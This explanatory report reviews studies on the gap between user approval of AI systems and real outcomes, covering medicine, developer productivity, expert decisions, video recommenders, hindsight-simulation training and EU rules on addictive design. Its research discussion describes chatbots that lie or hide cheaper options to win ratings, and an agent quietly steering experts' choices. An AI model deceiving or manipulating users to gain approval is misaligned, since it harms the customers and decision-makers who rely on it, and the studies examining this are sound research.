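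Patients can tell whether an answer is kind and easy to follow, but they often have trouble telling whether it is correct. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies. In five of six direct comparisons, raters found AI answers more empathetic than doctors' answers. Across four studies combined, the AI's average advantage was about one standard deviation, which is very large. In one study, raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

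The raters across the ten studies included patients, members of the public and health professionals. Doctors who care about their patients can still score low, because they often answer messages under time pressure, while a chatbot can write several considerate paragraphs in seconds. Results for patient satisfaction were mixed.

Clinicians who check an answer for accuracy and safety look for problems such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. A gentle reply telling someone with chest pain to rest might please the patient but fail this check. Richter and colleagues note that AI advice was occasionally inaccurate and recommend that physicians oversee it. However, they excluded 18 papers because they measured outcomes such as diagnostic accuracy instead of communication. Their review can't show whether the answers people rated highest were also the safest. They found no randomised trials of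 AI's effect on communication and no studies that measured trust over the long term.

One of the included studies came closer to measuring an outcome. When GPT-4 simplified pathology reports, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 and consultations took 70% less time. Patients who understand a report can better decide about treatment, if the simplified version is accurate. A clinician has to check its accuracy, because patients can also understand a summary that is wrong.

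### Developers who felt faster

A developer's time on a task is easier to measure than a patient's health. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in it had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they intended to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer was allowed to use AI, and those who were allowed did not have to use it.

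Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers could use AI. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The measured times came from the developers' own records for each task, so the error was not simply a failure to keep track of time. No developer did the same task both with and without AI. To judge the benefit, developers had to imagine how long a task would have taken without it, and they seem to have overestimated. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel shorter than writing it, since it takes less effort.

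Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. Several of the causes were specific to the setting, where developers knew the code extremely well and the projects had high standards. They warned against applying the result to other work or to later tools, and it is now weak evidence about current tools.

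### Does the error remain?

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

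The later estimates point to a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and they gave up less money by refusing because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without it. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

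Holding back tasks can make the speedup from AI look smaller than it is. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, the average saving is 30%. But if the developer submits only the first six, the experiment measures 10%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

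If so, developers are now right to believe that AI makes them faster, but they may still be wrong about how much. Developers' refusals to do paid work for METR without AI don't measure the speedup. They are an approval signal, and may show that working with AI is more pleasant as well as quicker. One developer compared going back to the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

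METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ if people use AI for tasks that matter less. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but they would never have spent a week on it.

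Some of these answers seem too high. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the first trial had a similar belief about their speed at the time. They thought AI saved them 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they were mistaken. The comparison is rough because the survey asked different people about a different quantity. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

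None of this shows how large the error is today. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI and may actually gain more from it than others. METR knows of only one field study that both asked people to estimate their gains and measured those people's actual gains, its own trial from early 2025. Repeating that trial with current tools would require people willing to give up the tools for a random half of their work.

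Outside software, the error seems to depend on who is using the AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategy problem with a purpose-built system of AI agents, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or alone. With AI, experienced managers did better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without doing better work. The researchers could not assign experience or education at random, so other differences between the managers may explain the pattern. But the pattern suggests that job experience guards against misjudging AI's help better than formal education does. Experience alone can't be enough, because the developers in METR's first trial knew their jobs very well and still misjudged AI's help.

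### Code that other people have to maintain

Code written quickly with AI might be harder for the next person to change, a problem that even an accurate measure of speed can miss. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each extended one of these versions, assigned at random, without AI.

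In the first phase, people with AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median. In the second, the researchers found no significant difference in how long the new developers took or in the quality of their code. They measured quality partly with an automatic score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to understand. If the AI helped or harmed the new developers, the effect was probably small.

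Any harm from the AI in this experiment would have fallen on people other than the developers who had used it. Those developers' satisfaction with the assistant could never have revealed such harm, so it is reassuring that the experiment found none. But the experiment used one fairly small application, and it took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents that write whole features by themselves. It also measured the code, not the developers who wrote it. Borg and colleagues leave "cognitive debt", the possibility that developers who hand over more of the thinking may understand less of their own systems, as a question for later research.

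*Everything but the Software* (2026) gives some idea of how code fares when AI agents write all of it. Three AI models each built a program by adding ten features one at a time, then had to extend it once more. Across 315 runs, they almost never broke a working feature. In some runs, the agents spent extra sessions tidying the code. This roughly doubled the cost of building the program and removed every overly complex function, but raised the share of hidden feature tests passed by only 1.4 percentage points.

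Tidy code was not always correct. With one of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, only eight of 21 tidied programs passed the tests after the final extension, compared with six of 21 with no extra sessions and 16 of 21 when the agents had used the extra sessions to review the code without changing it. The usual failure was a serious security problem, in which parts of the program that should only have been able to read data could use the newly added functions to change it. An AI judge gave the programs' workflows near-perfect ratings because the sample tasks it saw did not use those functions. The difference between tidying and reviewing came from one of many comparisons and may be due to chance. Still, a company that tracked tidiness or the judge's ratings would have missed the security problem, which a more thorough test found.

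### Experts who followed a coin flip

Much expert work involves choices with no correct answer to check against. Herdagdelen and colleagues studied such choices with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative, estimated whether its advisory programme made farms more productive, and recommended expanding or ending it. According to a German news report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

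The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another was whether to compare farms' adjusted productivity levels or the changes in their productivity over time. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

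Participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent.

The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have shaped the conclusion mainly through the steps leading to it. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have had trouble seeing this.

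Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The others may still have been aware of its influence. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reasons for doing so, wherever they first heard them, and can fairly call the conclusion their own if they find the argument convincing. But the coin flip shows that most would have found the opposite argument convincing too, so their explanations, however sincere, left out what had decided their choice.

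Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. According to IT之家, people with the agent also did better work, with severe flaws in 6% of their analyses compared with 55% of those done without it. Their median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who had an agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the improvement is real, an expert who was pleased with the agent had good reason to be.

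This may harm people who rely on several experts to check one another. Suppose two analysts working alone are equally likely to choose either option on each of four decisions. They will make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same preferences and each follows it 86% of the time, that rises to about 33%. A board that received two matching analyses might take them as independent confirmation, even though the match partly reflects the preferences of one model.

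People may follow an agent less in ordinary use, where it may have weaker preferences or present both options unprompted. The participants were also not making decisions for real farms. As KIberblick notes, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect this large is unlikely to depend on details of the analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and the expert makes the decisions that matter. The experts in this trial did make the decisions, but most would have decided differently if the coin had landed the other way.

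## Training signals and interfaces proposed as remedies

Developers can try to narrow the gap by adding a training signal that is closer to the outcome than clicks or ratings are, or by changing the interface to encourage users to think more before they accept what the system offers. Either approach can backfire despite good intentions, as the celebrity sleep reminders did when they kept people up later.

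### Ranking by questionnaire answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system that researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built and deployed. The platform asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", but only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. They can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" at the bottom of the screen while the video plays.

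The question appears in about 0.5% of video views, and users tap an answer fewer than 2% of the times it appears. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers but a million records of watch time.

EASQ learns from pairs of answers. Suppose a user was satisfied with video A and dissatisfied with video B. A satisfaction model gives each video a score, *s*, and training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

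where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the loss is 1.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is only 0.31, so training pushes the model towards the order that the user reported. The model also learns which features satisfying videos tend to share, so it can score videos that nobody has rated.

If the developers mixed these pairs into ordinary training, the behavioural data would outweigh them. EASQ therefore stores what it learns from the answers in a small separate part of the model, which behavioural data can't overwrite. Another training term pushes the main ranking to put A above B, and pushes harder when the main ranking separates the two videos by less than the satisfaction model does. Only the main ranking decides what people see, but because it learns partly from the satisfaction model, the answers also affect the feeds of people who never gave one.

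The team tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the platform, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gains in watch time and time in the app as "sustained user value", but a seven-day test can't establish that. If the half-life that platform experts estimated for social media is right, a week captures only about 15% of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily use. Even a lasting rise in watch time would not show that users benefit, because better videos and more hooks can both cause such a rise.

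The questionnaire answers are better evidence because viewers reported their satisfaction directly. But the question is about one video at the moment of watching, so it misses regret about a whole session. Viewers also watched and interacted more than usual with videos they called satisfying. That suggests they answered seriously, but it doesn't show how much their answers add to what their behaviour already revealed.

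### Correcting biased labels

The few people who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from everyone else. Suppose a platform shows the survey 10,000 times to regular users and 10,000 times to occasional ones. Regular users answer 4% of the time and are satisfied with 80% of videos, while occasional users answer 1% of the time and are satisfied with 40%. Of the 500 answers, 360 (72%) are "satisfied", but the true figure across both groups is 60%.

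One correction, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the probability of getting it. Each regular user's answer then counts 25 times and each occasional user's 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. The correction works only if the platform can predict who will answer. If annoyed viewers in both groups tend to swipe away without answering, the result will still be too favourable. EASQ's timing rule makes this more likely, because people who leave a long video within seven seconds never see the question.

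*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), later work at Kuaishou, addresses a different bias, in the behavioural data. Behavioural signals often conflict. For example, a viewer might watch a video of a car crash to the end without liking it, then like a friend's clip without finishing it, so watch time and likes would rank the two videos differently. Conventional training gives every pair of videos the same weight, so easy pairs, on which all the signals agree, can dominate what the model learns.

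Their system, UAME, gives each video a score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ². The probability that video *i* belongs above video *j* is

P(*i* above *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores differ by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the probability is 84%. If both uncertainties are 2, it falls to 69%. The system learns to assign more uncertainty to videos with conflicting signals. It then gives uncertain pairs more weight in training, from 0 for the least uncertain pair in a batch to 2 for the most uncertain.

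The team used questionnaire answers to check the idea. Across three million samples, uncertainty was higher where behaviour and answers ranked two videos differently, with a correlation of 0.65. Adding UAME to EASQ also raised a measure of how often a satisfying video came first, from 48% to 53%.

However, the signals can agree and still be wrong. A video that is hard to stop watching may get clicks, long viewing times and shares from people who later regret watching it. UAME would treat that agreement as a sign of certainty and give the video less attention. The evidence from live tests is also thin. In two seven-day tests, each on 5% of traffic, watch time rose by 0.03% when the team added UAME to an older ranking system and by 0.22% when they added it to EASQ. The other live measures also tracked use, such as likes and time in the app, and none came from the questionnaire.

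### Rating advice after seeing the result

A questionnaire during a video can't help with advice whose quality becomes clear only later. For these cases, Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It changes the order of events in training:

1. The customer consults the chatbot.
2. The customer buys a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next. For example, the customer might unpack the television and find that it lacks 8K.
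4. The customer sees this outcome and only then judges the service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice that gets good judgements.

The benefit comes from step 3. A rating at the end of a chat reflects what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. If *s* stands for the possible facts and *U*(*s*) for how good the customer's decision is if *s* is true, then

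immediate rating ≈ Σₛ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight rating ≈ Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

*b* is the customer's belief after the conversation, and *p* is the world model's estimate. Suppose a television with 8K is worth +1 to the customer, one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. None of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot falsely claims that one does, the customer might become 90% sure and expect a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. With hindsight, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

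The chatbot can change *b* but not *p*, because the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. It can still affect its hindsight rating by changing what the customer decides, which is what good advice should do.

In the simulated shop, one small chatbot had these results after training. The outcome score, described earlier, runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to +1 for the cheapest suitable product.

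| Training signal | Average rating (−1 to +1) | Average outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a large world model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as the world model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Hindsight feedback also improved outcomes in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. A chatbot trained only on shopping did better on general tests of truthfulness.

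The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each shopped for one imaginary product with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, then rated the chatbot. After learning whether any product they had bought met their requirement, they rated the chatbot again.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
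| Average outcome score | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought (first row), so a company might never notice the problem. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But participants spent no money, chose from a few set questions and had one clear requirement, so they had fewer ways to make mistakes than real shoppers do.

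### How accurate must the simulation be?

Participants in the human study gave their second ratings after receiving true information about the products, so those ratings don't test whether a model can predict what will happen to someone. Even during training, the simulation was fairly easy because the world model mainly had to infer whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting whether a course will lead to a better job is much harder.

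Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less damage than errors in the user's beliefs, because the chatbot can't cause errors in the simulation. This is a good argument about deception, but a world model can also reward mistakes that involve no deception. If it wrongly predicted that students learn most from complete solutions, it would train a tutor to provide them, even though the guarded tutor avoided the harm of complete solutions by giving hints.

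The best evidence on this point is in the last row of the table of simulated results, where the smaller world model predicted outcomes less accurately but the average outcome score fell only from +0.18 to +0.12. This suggests the method can tolerate some error. It doesn't show what happens when the world model is consistently wrong about something important, which is more likely when the adviser and the world model are the same model and have the same errors.

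The team also checked the simulated customers' preferences in ten shopping scenarios, and they matched the majority of 30 human participants every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between people. The check also covered only how customers judge a shop, not whether the simulated outcomes were right.

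The method can also fail when the chatbot leaves out information. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said a $950 model was the only suitable one, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the more expensive model, which did have adjustable racks. In what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the rater learns only about the purchased product and so has no reason to object. A rater with oracle hindsight sees the facts about every option and would find out about the cheaper model.

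Slow effects create a further problem. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach an ideal judgement as the simulated period gets longer. If *N* is the number of steps the rater sees, γ is the discount per step and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the remaining error is at most

γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99, so the whole future is worth at most 100. After a week of hindsight, the error could still be as large as 92. After a year, it is at most 2.5. But the proof takes the simulated outcomes as given, and predictions usually get worse the further ahead they go. A developer who extends the simulation to catch slow harms may therefore train on unreliable predictions. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations.

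### Training for longer periods

Denton and colleagues want developers to measure such effects in real users. They propose "long-horizon alignment", in which developers train AI systems on how people fare over days, months and years of use as well as on individual responses. They note that training from written principles reduces reliance on ratings, but that responses are generally still judged one at a time.

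The paper proposes that developers treat immediate usefulness and later well-being as separate goals, find out when the two conflict, and decide how to balance them. For example, reassurance after every argument may comfort someone at the time but leave them less able to resolve conflicts. Developers would also have to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by which values. The paper acknowledges that this raises a question of paternalism, because cultures and individuals disagree about what well-being is.

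Denton and colleagues acknowledge that all this is hard to measure. Diaries and surveys that follow the same people for months are hard to run on a large scale. Even when someone's life changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the AI caused it, let alone which of its behaviours did. The evidence also usually arrives after developers have finished the model, and it rarely affects how they train the next one.

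Random assignment could establish cause and effect. A developer could give two groups different versions of an assistant for six months, as platforms do with holdout groups. But the developer might replace both versions before the study ended, so the most useful findings would be about behaviours that carry over to later models, such as how readily an assistant gives complete answers. The paper reviews existing evidence and sets out an agenda, but does not train or test a system of this kind.

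*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) offers one possible example of a longer training signal in a narrower setting. Its system makes 12 decisions a week about suggesting physical activity but gets only one outcome score, at the end of the week. Because that score alone can't show which suggestions helped, the system divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions using intermediate results observed after each one, such as how active the person was.

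It also adds a bonus based on how useful the person finds the system. If Φ(*w*) is perceived usefulness in week *w*, the bonus is γΦ(*w* + 1) − Φ(*w*). With γ equal to 1, a user whose score goes from 3 to 5, back to 3 and up to 5 again produces bonuses of +2, −2 and +2. The total is 2, the same as for a single lasting rise, so the system gains nothing by lowering a user's score and then raising it again. The method needs a good weekly outcome to divide up, which general-purpose assistants lack.

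### Explanations that people have to work through

Changing the interface doesn't require predicting the future, because it relies on users to judge better for themselves. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of presenting advice. They asked 98 people to guess whether 40 claims were true or false, then let them request advice and change their answers. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, using evidence they knew to be relevant.

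The plainest style was to state the key fact. A scaffolded style led people through the reasoning step by step. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the steps were that the wall had to withstand swords and spears, so it didn't need such a strong material, and that builders of the time mostly used stone or earth. Other styles involved asking questions, adding distracting context, leaving out important facts or including absurd statements.

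Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. The scaffolded style had the largest reported gain, at 21.6 percentage points, but ranked third in participants' preferences. Their favourite style, which surrounded the key fact with extra context, had a gain of 10.3 points that could be due to chance. One participant liked this style for being "quick and uncomplicated".

The ranking is uncertain. Sabouri and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the plain style produced the largest gain, and the styles ranked second to fifth in preference, including the scaffolded and plain ones, were statistically tied. The better-supported finding is that people clearly preferred a style that didn't reliably help them. The study doesn't show that they dislike scaffolding.

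Each style also appeared with only five claims, always the same five, so some styles may have had claims that were easier to correct. Because 65% of the claims were false, advice that merely made people suspicious could raise their scores, which may be why absurd statements appeared to improve accuracy by 17.7 points.

Making people work harder did not always help. Advice phrased as questions took 18 seconds longer per claim than plain advice and did not improve accuracy. Scaffolded advice took about 12 seconds longer. The difference may be that scaffolded advice gave people the facts they needed, while the questions often required facts they didn't have.

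The benefit also depends on the user. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) discusses experiments on "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think for themselves before they rely on AI. They reduced overreliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy thinking hard. People also tended to engage when they felt able to solve the problem and to follow the AI when they didn't. Those who most need the prompt may therefore benefit least from it, while experts may find it patronising. A system could adapt to each person, but someone would have to decide who needs help with thinking.

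Some people welcome the extra effort. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that helps learners ask an AI more specific questions. Participants often found the added pause productive, and one said it helped them learn "instead of being fed the exact answer". They rated the tool slightly higher than an ordinary version for helping them judge their own questions (5.7 versus 5.1), though this difference could be due to chance. These findings are opinions about the tool, and according to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), researchers have largely not tested whether such designs improve the quality of finished work or whether better habits last once the scaffold is removed.

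### An adviser that comments on the user's plan

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants for investors. One recommended funds at the press of a button. The other asked users to write down their own plan and the reasons for it, then commented on it, for instance by pointing out that two of the chosen funds overlapped. The 21 participants, most of whom had invested in such funds before, each used both assistants in random order to manage an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old.

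| Measure | Recommends funds | Comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 11 people | 10 people |
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A company that asked people how confident they were would have chosen the recommending assistant, while one that waited to measure satisfaction with the result would have chosen the commenting one. However, the gap in satisfaction was only five people out of 21, and Reicherts and colleagues report no significance tests. Portfolios became slightly better spread across countries with the commenting assistant and across sectors with the recommending one, so neither clearly produced better portfolios.

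Participants also saw only a single invented future. Because a sensible portfolio can lose money over two years while a reckless one does well, hindsight ratings of investments partly reward luck. This problem hardly arises with 8K televisions. A simulation could reduce this problem by showing each person many possible futures.

People's reasons for their preferences help explain the even split. Some liked having a specific suggestion to act on, while others felt it shut them out of the decision. Writing a plan made people think, but several found it tiresome. Participants who already had a detailed plan often got little from the comments beyond reassurance, and one admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. The commenting assistant therefore seemed most useful to people who were still making up their minds.

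### When the more useful design is less popular

A company that offers a demanding but useful assistant risks losing customers to a rival whose assistant is easier and more flattering. Inside the company, a team that tests both kinds of assistant and keeps the one with higher ratings or more use will also drop the useful one, without anyone deciding to harm users. The enrichment-based algorithm is even harder for a company to justify, because its best recommendation is sometimes to leave the service.

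This difficulty does not arise when users like the better design just as much. In the shopping study, the immediate ratings of 3.74 and 3.69 suggest that a company could have switched to the more honest chatbot with little loss of approval. The company might still have sold less, because an honest chatbot sometimes has to say that no product is suitable.

Whether honesty pays depends partly on who bears the cost of a bad purchase. Suppose a shop earns $50 on each product a customer keeps and loses $30 on each return. A misleading chatbot sells 100 products, and customers return 64 of them. An honest one sells 60, and customers return 14.

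| Chatbot | Profit if customers can return products | Profit if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | −$120 | $5,000 |
| Honest | $1,880 | $3,000 |

The shop has a financial reason to train its chatbot on outcomes if customers can return products. Otherwise, it profits from a misleading chatbot unless disappointed customers stay away or warn others. This suggests that the conflict will be weaker for products people can easily judge after buying, and stronger for products such as pensions, where people may not know for decades whether they chose well.

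The conflict also weakens when the buyer isn't the user. A school can choose a tutor by its effect on exam marks even if pupils would prefer one that gives them the answers. An employer can likewise choose a tool that keeps staff from losing skills, though the employer may care more about this month's output.

When users are evenly divided between two designs, as in the investment study, a company can offer both. Sabouri and colleagues similarly suggest a "reflection mode" that users can turn on. This respects people's choices and avoids driving away those who want quick answers. But people may turn it off when they are tired or in a hurry, which may be when they most need it.

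### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it measures | Main cost | How it can go wrong or be gamed | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by questionnaire | Satisfaction with a video while watching | Interruptions, and fewer than 100 answers per million views | Video makers can urge fans to tap "satisfied" | Seven-day live test, with 0.5–0.9% more "satisfied" answers |
| Giving conflicting signals more weight | Disagreement between predicted behaviours | A more complex model, but no extra questions | Videos that are tempting by every measure escape correction | Closer match with questionnaire answers in past data |
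| Hindsight simulation | Judgement of a decision after a simulated result | Building and checking the simulator | The adviser can hide better options or exploit the simulator's errors | Experiment with 200 people, in which regret was 23% instead of 64% |
| Long-horizon training | Skills, relationships and well-being over months or years | Slow, expensive studies | Developers can pick a convenient measure or period | Studies of long-term harm, but no test of the remedy |
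| Scaffolded explanations | Accuracy of the user's own judgement | About 12 extra seconds per claim | Orderly steps can make a false conclusion convincing | Experiment with 98 people, with a gain of 21.6 points on five claims |
| Comments on the user's plan | Diversification, and satisfaction before and after the result | Twice as much of the user's time | Comments can simply confirm the plan | Experiment with 21 people, in which more were satisfied afterwards |

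Hindsight simulation has the strongest evidence of improving an outcome, but only for a simple purchase. The two ranking methods were tested on a real platform with far more people, but those tests measured use or momentary satisfaction. A platform could connect the two approaches by asking a few hundred viewers the next morning about videos they had called satisfying the night before. If most still thought the time well spent, their answers from the night before would be a reasonable training signal. If many had changed their minds, the platform could train its satisfaction model to predict the morning answers instead.

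## Regulation, lawsuits and policy proposals

Companies have little reason to adopt a design that benefits users but reduces use, so regulators and courts have begun to demand changes. Both can also make companies hand over internal data and documents that outside researchers rarely see. But their decisions can't replace experiments, because a regulator may act on a risk before anyone has measured the harm, and a jury may decide only what happened to one person.

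### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its two main provisions for these companies are Articles 34 and 35 (Julian Morgan, *Press-Release Governance*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). Article 34 requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. According to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Schjødt, two of the Act's four categories of systemic risk concern behavioural addiction.

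The European Commission enforces these duties. It has to prove that the company examined a risk inadequately or did too little about it, but not that a feed harmed a particular person. In 2026 the Commission announced three sets of preliminary findings about addictive design and recommendation.

| | TikTok (February) | Instagram and Facebook (July) | TikTok's "For You" feed (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
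| Features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | The same four | Recommending more of whatever a user watches or likes |
| What the company neglected, according to the Commission | Minors' night-time use, how often people open the app | Minors' night-time use, how formats such as reels could lead to compulsive use | How the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos |
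| Why existing safeguards fall short | Time limits are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | The same, and safety tips do too little | Efforts to vary the feed and the "not interested" button have too little effect |
| Changes sought | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, improve user controls, test regularly |

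All three findings are provisional. The companies can read the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. It can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but only in a final decision. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion. Morgan notes that the Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. At that pace, decisions in these three cases would come in about July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, and appeals could add years. A company can also settle earlier by making binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 in a separate dispute about advertising.

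A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company called the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

### The evidence behind the findings

The European Commission based its February and July findings on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, on published research, and on interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes a feed that keeps "rewarding" users with new content and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". This autopilot mode closely resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

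Although night-time use is not in itself a harm, a company that has figures on minors' use at night and omits them from its risk assessment has not examined the risk properly, whatever the figures show. The charge of poor assessment is therefore easier to prove than the claim about autopilot.

Field experiments offer some guidance on the changes the European Commission wants. The app limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment reduced use, so firmer limits can work, at least for people who choose to set them. Breaks are riskier, because celebrity sleep reminders on a Chinese platform increased late-night use. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for "effective" breaks, and the qualifier is important because a rule that required breaks without testing them could have the same result.

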